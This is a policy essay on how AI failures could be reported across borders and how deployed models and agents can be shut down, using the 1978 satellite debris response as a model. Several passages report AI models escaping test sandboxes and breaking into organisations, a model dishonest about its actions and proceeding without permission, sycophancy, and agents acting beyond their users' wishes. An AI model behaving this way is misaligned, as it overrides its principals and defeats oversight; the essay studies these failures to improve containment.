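The provider of a hosted model is best placed to see a failure, because every request passes through its computers. OpenAI's experience shows that seeing a failure is not enough. A team at the company saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's technical report, published in August, acknowledged several missed warnings.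 NORAD was in a similar position in November 1977.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases only through that review, so it could not have warned anyone earlier.

Sometimes the victim notices the failure first. Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it on 13 July, two days later. Its investigators counted some 17,600 actions by the intruding agent over four days, about three a minute, most of which had failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face went to the police, according to The National (2026), and told the public on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not confirm who was responsible until about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's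 *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Canada waited longer for answers in 1978, but it knew whose satellite had landed.

California's office accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, so a victim like Hugging Face can file one. Public reporting matters even more for open-weight models, because their makers cannot see what happens on other people's computers. The first sign of trouble would probably come from someone harmed by a copy of the model.

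A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

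Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who sit inside banks. This makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can act on what he finds, while METR is a private organisation. The right to publish is valuable for learning whether a company tests its models properly, but it is a poor substitute for a warning. A delay of some weeks may be reasonable for a study of a flaw the company is repairing, but not in an emergency.

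The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Schiff also wants the law to require monitors inside every such company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and its allies told the Senate in September, before either company's arrangement, that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

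### How a warning could cross a border

National cyber-emergency teams are the most likely to carry an urgent warning about AI. They routinely exchange technical details of attacks, and many have someone on duty at night, but they can only forward the information they have. On 31 July 2026 Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), which told Thai readers that more outside organisations had been affected than OpenAI first reported. OpenAI had disclosed the breach ten days earlier and posted an update on 29 July. ThaiCERT's notice came within two days of the update, but contained only information that was already public.

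Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, must keep a contact point that police in other member countries can reach at any hour. It is meant to help investigators, for example by getting a foreign company to preserve its server logs before it deletes them. Canada and the United States belong to the convention, and China does not.

Scientists in the international network of national AI institutes know more about AI models than any police force does, and could tell a colleague abroad within minutes whether a report of a failure was plausible. Ten members, including Canada, the United States and the EU, launched the network in November 2024, and it has concentrated on joint tests and methods of measurement. Because its scientists are researchers, a warning would also have to reach someone with the authority to act, at any hour.

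Other systems record incidents without alerting anyone. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework that lists 29 kinds of information about an AI incident. The framework makes reports from different countries comparable, which helps people who study failures over several years. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticises the OECD's collection of incidents for lacking a proper classification and for depending on the OECD's continued support, and proposes a reporting hub established by American law. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists the Hugging Face breach as incident 1604 and links it to twelve published reports.

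Canada and the United States can use the close contact between their cyber agencies, but they have published no AI counterpart to their joint radiological plan. Washington and Beijing have less to build on. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not commit either side to reporting an AI failure. An existing telephone line may not help in a crisis. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

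### An AI version of the 1986 nuclear convention

In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents to one another. Arnold and Llerena propose a narrower arrangement, in which the United States and its close allies would share selected reports. They note that the EU AI Act already lets the Commission share such reports with any country that signs a confidentiality agreement.

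The case for a treaty is strongest for the many countries that have no large AI company of their own. They have customers of foreign models but no regulator that receives the developers' reports. The simplest parts of the Notification Convention, such as its contact points, would be the most useful to them. Contact points cost little, and having them in place would settle Weiss's question of whom to warn before a crisis began.

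Secrecy is an obstacle. Companies fear exposing their trade secrets, and a full account of the Hugging Face breach in its first days would have included a software flaw that nobody had yet repaired. Sending that account to a hundred governments would have given some of them a means of attack. A first warning can leave out the flaw, since a recipient mainly needs to know which system is failing, what it does and how to cut it off. States would surely exempt their military AI, as they exempted nuclear weapons in 1986.

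Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a victim can use a frank report in court. In the United States, airline pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes their names, and the pilots get some protection from penalties. TinyFish, a technology newsletter, notes that an industry proposal for sharing reports on failing AI agents offers no such protection.

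False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good monitor. Suppose a program had screened Anthropic's 141,000 test runs, caught all three real break-ins and wrongly flagged one run in a thousand. It would have raised 141 false alarms and three real ones, so about 98 percent of its alerts would have been wrong. A company's staff could check all 144 alerts in a day or two before forwarding any, but the checking would delay the warning.

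Rivalry need not prevent a warning, since even Moscow answered Washington's questions in January 1978. But an AI failure can be harder to trace than a nuclear accident. Other countries detected the radiation from Chernobyl, whereas an AI agent's traffic may not identify its maker, so a government that stays silent has a fair chance of escaping blame. Reporting a failure also reveals what the model can do. A rival that learns the model can break out of a sandbox may be more interested in that capability than grateful for the warning.

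The hardest thing to agree on is what counts as an incident. Unlike radioactivity, AI failures don't come in units that any laboratory can measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later, even though one government was writing rules for its own companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels and reports of near misses, so that less depends on a single definition.

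Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice while the company is still dealing with the problem, and a full report afterwards. A treaty could require the notice once an operator has tried to stop a system and failed, which the operator would know without counting the damage. This rule would require notice of a runaway agent on the first day, but it would not have done so in the Hugging Face breach, because the models seem to have been active on the internet for several days before anyone tried to stop them.

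## How a deployed AI system can be shut down

A warning does little good unless someone can stop the system. The provider of a hosted model can usually shut it down within about a day, even before understanding the fault. An AI agent is harder to stop because it has access to accounts at other companies and may have set up payments or programs there that continue without it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

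### Six things that an operator or government can withdraw

| What to withdraw | Who can do it | How fast | What users lose | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | The provider | Hours to about a day | Whatever the new version did better | Advice given and actions taken |
| The whole service | The provider, sometimes on its government's order | Hours | Every product built on the service | The same, plus half-finished jobs |
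| Access for some users | The provider, or internet companies on a government's order | Hours to days | The service, for one country or group | Harm done through users elsewhere |
| An agent's connected accounts and scheduled tasks | The user, the provider, or the bank or email company | Minutes for one account, longer for millions | Routine work such as paying bills | Messages sent, purchases made, code changed |
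| Rented computing | The cloud company | Minutes, once it knows which machines | Other programs on those machines | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Downloaded copies | Each person who has one | Minutes for one copy, never for all | Whatever that person used the model for | All the other copies |

The times for accounts, computing and downloaded copies are estimates, since there seems to be no large case with published times.

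### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and sometimes fed their anger or encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company monitored use of the model over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it did not require replacing the model. On Monday OpenAI began moving everyone back to the previous version. The move took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

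Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Tuesday 29 April that the old version of GPT-4o was back for all free users and that he hoped it would be back for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces his post and puts the number of active users at 500 million.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took roughly three of them to discover the problem. An instant switch back on Sunday night would have saved less than two days. The delay in discovering the problem mattered less for a chatbot than it would for an agent. If an agent with 2.5 million daily users made one wrong purchase a day for every thousand users, it would make 7,500 wrong purchases in three days.

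Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it because the automated tests looked good and people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

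OpenAI restored the old version before it had worked all of this out. A rollback can work without a diagnosis, as long as the old version lacks the fault. OpenAI's rollback also left little to repair, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to visit crashed computers one by one. It did not undo the advice people had already received, which some had presumably acted on.

OpenAI promised afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could block its release. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that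 the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A model is much easier to withdraw before release than after, because nobody depends on it yet.

### The order against Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, fourteen months after the GPT-4o rollback, the US government forced a faster withdrawal. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the technology foreigners may receive. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners.

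Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later.

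The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider can withdraw access selectively only if it already knows who its users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such nationality checks.

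Companies that had built on Fable 5 lost it too. Vercel, which gives programmers access to many AI models through one service, said it did not know "if or when" the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic's older models still worked, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly nineteen days, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

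*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention suspended general access to a model. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok in January, but only for people within their borders. The US government could do more because the company was American.

The government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, not because the system was out of control. Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. It tested other models and found that several could do the same things, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the capability that worried the government remained available in other models during the almost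 three weeks that Fable 5 was off the market.

Export controls are also an odd tool for stopping a faulty system. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept using the model, and a defective agent could have gone on harming them and anyone they dealt with. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

Other countries had no part in the decision, although their citizens lost access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future models. He kept the option of reimposing them.

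A Canadian government facing a runaway American AI agent would want Washington to have the power to shut the agent down, and to do so within hours. It would be less happy if Washington used the same power without explanation and a Canadian hospital lost a model it relied on.

### Connected accounts, scheduled tasks and rented computers

An agent cannot make new decisions without its model, but some of its earlier decisions can still take effect. If a user tells an agent to handle the rent and it sets up a monthly transfer to the wrong account, the bank will keep making that transfer even if the agent no longer exists. A rule that forwards email to a stranger, or a program the agent installed on a company's server, will also keep running. Someone has to find each of these and cancel it where it runs.

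Other tasks run on the provider's own schedule, such as checking a user's inbox every morning. Withdrawing the model stops them, but they may start again when the service returns unless the provider has suspended them separately. Suspending a task is better than deleting it, because the list of tasks helps show what the agent has done.

How easily anyone can cut an agent off from an account depends on how the user connected it. In the better arrangement, the agent receives its own digital key, called a token, which the bank can cancel while the customer still logs in as usual. Plaid could in principle end all of an agent's bank connections at once.

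Some users give an agent their password. In October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some were apparently trying to do things their users had not asked for. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The News International's *US bank accounts at risk as unauthorised AI agents gain access* (2026) reports that the agents had logged in with valid credentials supplied by the customers, and that the banks trying to contain them included Bank of America and JP Morgan. If a bank cannot distinguish an agent from the customer, it may have to lock the account, which also shuts out the customer.

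Cutting an agent off can do harm too. A person who relies on an agent to pay the electricity bill may not notice for weeks that nobody is paying it. Much of what the agent has done will also remain. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can undo an email that the recipient has read. Programmers can reverse changes to code fairly easily if they keep a history of every edit and the agent's edits carry its name. Otherwise they have to review everything written while the agent was active.

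A cloud company can turn off the machines running an agent even if the agent's operator refuses to help, because the company owns them. It first has to work out which of its customers is running the agent. Switching off that customer's machines also stops every other program on them, and shutting a whole data centre would affect thousands of unrelated businesses. The operator may have stored copies of the agent with a different cloud company, perhaps in another country, and could restart it there.

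### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

The maker of an open-weight model can remove the files from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but this only slows new downloads. Many people who already have a copy will never hear about the fault.

The Conficker worm is a discouraging precedent. If people replaced a faulty model as slowly as they removed Conficker, 63% of copies would still be in use a year later.

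Governments have some ways to reach these copies. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, which most people rent, so cloud companies could stop many copies if they could identify them. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, where no company can switch them off.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. Withdrawing a leading hosted model because of its capabilities may therefore gain only those months before people can download a comparable one. Withdrawing a model because of a fault can solve the problem permanently, since other companies' models may not share the fault.

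The lack of a recall also protects users. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would still have had the model on 12 June, whatever the US government ordered. The hospital can also stop its copy immediately, without contacting a provider.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

All these measures act on computers and accounts, so they do not depend on the model's consent. Shutdown is still safer if an agent in the middle of a task does not interfere. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported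 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which could leave operators with less time to act.

RAND, an American research organisation, published three studies in 2025 on what to do if an AI system escapes human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no shared way of recognising such an event and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They warned that containment might fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system and practise alerting the right people. They also recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who speak up. California and the EU have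 since set deadlines for reporting certain incidents.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times that year. Participants played senior officials advising an American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had disabled vehicles, robots and water systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, in the second half of the exercise, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

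The officials' first difficulty was that the right response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, but if it was an AI system, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In all four runs, participants wanted to turn off the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running. They doubted the government could do this, because it lacked a list of the machines and a quick way to work with the companies that built them, some of which were foreign. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis.

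These findings show what informed people think they would need, but they don't test what works. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, the agents had already spread almost everywhere, so participants unsurprisingly found them nearly impossible to stop. The lack of a list of machines is a more useful finding because it would also be a problem in a much milder emergency.

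### Cutting networks and other drastic measures

Some participants in the exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the agents. Vermeer (2025) examined that idea and two others for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the American government. He looked for measures the United States might take quickly by itself.

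A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse is strong only over a limited area. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a data centre's walls might protect its computers while the power grid that people depend on was badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

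Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it can't be done from one place. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the internet's networks, over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and large companies have their own private lines. One option is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system that already had the numerical addresses could keep using them. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and the people trying to stop the AI would lose their connections.

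Vermeer's third option was to release a second AI program to hunt down the first. He considered this more precise but speculative, because the second program might also get out of control.

He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable and that countries needed to plan together before a crisis. He thought cutting the power to a group of data centres, or even a region, would probably be better if responders know which machines to target. For an agent that pays invoices twice, nobody would need to cut the power unless the provider and the cloud companies had both failed to stop it.

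Newer work concentrates on preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) proposes a five-level scale, which could help set the missing threshold for an emergency. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The institute expects loss of control to be gradual, so the lower levels may matter more in practice. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, also distinguish degrees of loss of control.

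Gruetzemacher (2026), who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, noted that very little research dealt with what to do after control is lost. His framework includes circuit-breakers that governments and companies would install beforehand, and shutdowns that several countries would carry out together. China may be willing to discuss such measures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that a Chinese standards committee added preventing loss of control to its AI safety framework that year, and that it called for cooperation on the problem.

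A shutdown plan also has to account for the people who use the system. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that countries need resilience as they build AI agents into complex systems. If hospitals and banks can manage without an agent for a few days, its provider can switch it off at the first serious sign of trouble. Otherwise, the provider will be tempted to keep the agent running while it waits for more evidence.

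## The 1978 arrangement applied to a failing AI agent

In this invented example, an American company runs a personal agent on a hosted model, with 9 million accounts in the United States and 1 million in Canada. One Wednesday morning, the company releases an update that has the agent tidy every user's address book, including the bank details of people the user pays. In a few accounts, the agent copies a bank number from the wrong email. It then leaves a note of the "correction" in the user's shared files. Other users' agents read the note, treat it as an instruction and make the same mistake.

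The number of altered accounts doubles every 12 hours and reaches about 1,000 by 9 a.m. on Monday, when the company notices. It restores the agent's previous version, but that version also follows the notes, so the company suspends the agent. Some of the agent's tasks run on other companies' computers, and the last of them stops at 9 p.m. By then the fault has altered 2,000 accounts, or one in 5,000.

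A much smaller failure has already reached Canada from an American company. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Muse agreed to a sale without Robb's knowledge, gave the buyer his home address and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" when the man arrived late at night. Robb and the buyer made up, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Robb and Meta could settle this between themselves, but a failure involving 2,000 users and a hundred banks would need more organisation.

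Each part of the 1978 arrangement depended on something about the debris or its owner that is different for the agent.

| Part | Debris in 1978 | Altered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Radar could follow the satellite from outside | Only the company's logs show the whole pattern |
| Notification | Washington knew first and could tell Ottawa | The company knows first, and Washington may know no more than Ottawa |
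| Offer of help | Detectors and experts that Canada lacked | Logs that belong to the company |
| Joint search under one lead | Objects lying on one country's land | Records at many companies in two countries |
| Claim for costs | One state to bill, under a treaty | A company, with no treaty |

### The first hour

On Monday morning the company's staff have to decide whether anything is wrong, which can be hard. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes internal posts by Meta employees who had received messages from Muse that seemed meant for other people. One man who had never discussed banking with Muse received balances for accounts at two financial companies and feared they were someone else's. Meta's spokesman said the model had made up many such messages, and Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.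 Meta had reason to stop Muse at once if it was leaking other people's balances, but an ordinary correction might have been enough if it was making the numbers up.

NORAD let the two governments track the satellite without relying on Moscow. Nobody outside the company can track the agent in a comparable way. Banks come closest, because they can see customers' payment details change. But if the 1,000 altered accounts are spread over a hundred banks, each bank has ten, which would hardly stand out.

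An automatic limit might detect the failure sooner than a person would. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit-breakers for accidental failures and compares them to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. The proposal is meant for catastrophes, but the idea also works on a small scale. The company could cap how many bank details the agent may change in an hour without a person's approval. The cap would have to be higher than the normal number of changes, so the first few hundred mistakes would still get through.

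No rule requires the company to tell either government within the hour. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's reporting law did not apply even to the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Under Canada's privacy law, a wrong number in an address book may not count as a leak.

Under the 1978 practice, Washington would also call Ottawa. That fails here because Washington has nothing to pass on until the company reports the failure, so the company would have to call both countries' cyber agencies itself. It has time to check its facts first, because at this rate of spread an hour's delay adds about 6 percent to the number of altered accounts, or some 60 accounts.

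### The first day

Carter's offer was valuable because NEST had instruments and experience that Canada lacked. American officials could offer Canada analysts on Monday afternoon, but they don't have the company's logs. The help Canada most needs has to come from the company, which may offer it quickly if it admits the fault. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, saying he had spent the previous 24 hours working with OpenAI on the July break-in. Delangue had already suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

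Phone and computer makers would also have to help, so somebody would need to know whom to call at Apple and Google. Reuters worked with the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, to test how Muse could read private messages. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed the tool users connect their apps with and relied on broader permissions from its initial setup. If the company in the example told users to disconnect their accounts in the agent's own menu, the agent might keep some of its access. According to Paul, Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

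Under present rules, nobody is in charge of all this. The company makes decisions about its service, each bank makes decisions about its own customers, and Canada's privacy commissioner may open an investigation. The online forum post *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and calls the difficulty "fundamentally institutional". Canada did not face that question in 1978 because the debris was on its land.

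The nearest equivalent would be to let each government direct what happens to its residents' accounts, while the company runs one technical search for both. This works for most users, but it gets awkward when a Canadian resident has wrongly paid someone from an account at an American bank, since Ottawa can't instruct that bank. The governments also can't divide by residence the decision about when the company may switch the agent back on.

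Suspending the agent stops new mistakes but does not recover data or money that has already got out. In October 2026 Meta stopped a sharing feature in Muse after researchers found thousands of shared chats in public internet records. The chats included data on employees' absences and a job candidate's confidential preparations, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). Anyone who had copied those chats still had them. In the example, a payment that went out on Monday afternoon is in a stranger's account, and the bank has to ask for it back.

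### The first week

The search begins on Tuesday. The update tidied everyone's address book, so the logs show changes in nearly every account, most of them correct. A program has to find the suspicious ones by comparing each new bank number with the emails it came from. Suppose the program catches 95 percent of the wrongly altered accounts and flags 0.1 percent of the rest by mistake.

| | Altered | Not altered | Total |
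|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 9,998 | 11,898 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,988,002 | 9,988,102 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 16 percent of the flagged accounts have been altered. The program wrongly flags only one sound account in a thousand, but there are 5,000 sound accounts for every altered one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by about five to one. At five minutes per account, a person would need about 990 hours to check all the flagged accounts.

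The searchers of 1978 had a similar backlog, because each long flight produced data that took their computers 48 to 56 hours to analyze. Reviewing the accounts would take about as many hours as analyzing twenty such flights, but the review is much easier to speed up. The 1978 teams had few computers and could not quickly get more, whereas a hundred reviewers could finish the accounts in ten hours. Ten people could review Canada's share, about 1,190 flagged accounts, in the same time.

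A reviewer has to read private correspondence or ask the user, who may not answer for days. Some users won't know their plumber's correct bank number. The helicopter crews didn't have this difficulty, because anyone with the right instruments could inspect a piece of metal on a frozen lake.

The crews of 1978 checked a hit twice, first from an aircraft and then from a helicopter, before anyone went to it on foot. The company could similarly run a second program on only the flagged accounts. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of the altered accounts and clears 95 percent of the others. That leaves 2,305 accounts to review, of which 78 percent have actually been altered, and cuts the review to about 190 hours. However, another 95 altered accounts would go unreviewed. The two programs would also need to use different evidence, because a second program that relied on the same clue as the first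 would repeat its mistakes.

Even with only one program, the search misses 100 altered accounts. Only about one in 100,000 of the accounts the program passed is altered, so someone checking them at random would need more than 8,000 hours to find one. The company can never show that it has found every altered account, just as the searchers in 1978 could not show that they had found everything.

It therefore needs the public's help. In 1978 signs went up in several northern towns telling residents to report unusual debris, and by the fourth day officials were confident that they had found and warned everyone out on the land in the search area. A company can write to 10 million people in an afternoon. A message inside the customer's banking app would be safer than the obvious choice, email, which fraudsters imitate and which the agent has been reading and filing on its users' behalf.

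The banks could also hold payments to the changed payees in flagged accounts until the user confirms them. Officials took a similar step in 1978 when they restricted travel in an area north of Snowdrift for about a month. The hold would be unnecessary for about 10,000 of the 11,900 users and would make a few of them late with their rent.

Restarting the agent is the riskiest step of the week. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment before the threat is fully neutralised brings the original problem back. In the example, neutralising the threat means deleting the notes in the shared files. If the notes in the 100 missed accounts survived and the company switched the agent on again, the total would return to 2,000 in about 52 hours. The searchers in 1978 could tolerate missing some fragments because those left at the bottom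 of a lake didn't multiply.

The claim for costs would also be quite different. The central search would add little to it, since 990 hours is roughly half a year's work for one person. Most of the loss falls on users whose money went to the wrong people. Paul reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for people whose agents make bad purchases "murky". Canada could not bill Washington as it billed Moscow, but it could still separate its extra costs from those it would have had anyway, as it did in 1978, and any later lawsuit would need that separation.

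### What a day's delay costs

If the number of altered accounts doubles every 12 hours, and the company stops the agent some hours later than 9 p.m. on Monday, then

altered accounts = 2,000 × 2^(hours of delay / 12)

A fault that does not copy itself might instead spoil a steady 2,000 accounts a day.

| Delay in stopping the agent | Doubling every 12 hours | Steady 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
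| 12 hours | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 day | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 days | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 days | 128,000 | 8,000 |

One day's delay quadruples the damage in one case and doubles it in the other. After a little over six days of doubling, the fault would reach all 10 million accounts. In practice it would slow down before then, because more and more of the notes would reach agents that had already made the mistake. The formula therefore holds only for the early days, which are the ones that matter for a warning.

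Debris, by contrast, becomes less dangerous with time. Dean and Lackenbauer report that radiation levels in September 1978 were a fifth of what they had been in January. A searcher who arrived eight months late would have found a safer object in or near the same place. Washington learned that the Soviets had lost control 13 days before it told Ottawa. The delay left Canada less time to prepare but did not create more debris, whereas the agent would have run through every account in half that time.

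A three-day reporting deadline like New York's is slow for a fault like this one. A late report does harm when people who had not been told could have acted, as the banks could have. Otherwise, it does no harm if the company is already stopping the agent as fast as anyone could.

Waiting also improves the evidence, so a careful company will be tempted to wait. On the Friday evening, three days before the agent stopped, only about 31 accounts had gone wrong. The same program would have flagged some 10,000 accounts that evening, about 29 of them correctly, and any sensible engineer would have concluded that the program was broken. If the agent had run until Tuesday evening, 43 percent of the flags would have been correct, but 8,000 accounts would already have been altered. A company that waits to act until most of its alarms are real therefore lets the fault grow.

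### If anyone can download the model

Suppose the model behind the agent is open-weight, and the 10 million accounts belong to people who run it on their own computers or through hundreds of small companies. Nobody can suspend the agent for everyone, and nobody has the logs.

Partial repair achieves little in this version. If owners repaired nine in ten altered accounts but left their agents running, and the remaining tenth kept spreading at the same rate, the total would return to its original level in 40 hours. Everyone has to delete the notes at roughly the same time, or change their agents to ignore the notes.

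The warnings and technical help in the 1978 arrangement carry over better than the rest. The maker could publish the checking program for owners to run themselves, much as officials eventually lent dosimeters to northern communities. But if the program gave an owner a warning, the odds would still be about five to one that it was false. Many owners would stop checking after hearing about false warnings from a neighbour or two. A single lead government would have almost nothing to command, although it could tell its own cloud companies and banks what to look for.

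A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen security around model weights. This would protect the provider's ability to switch the model off, as well as its trade secrets.

### If the operator is in a rival state and says little

If the company is in a rival state and answers questions as Moscow did, with reassurance and few facts, the situation is closest to that of 1978. Canada and the United States are both victims and neither is to blame, so they would probably work together easily.

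The governments would have to work from outside the agent. Banks could cancel its access, Apple and Google could remove the app, and internet providers could block the company's computers. These steps might stop the agent within a day or two without the operator's help. In this respect the governments would be better off than in 1978, when no one could do anything about the satellite.

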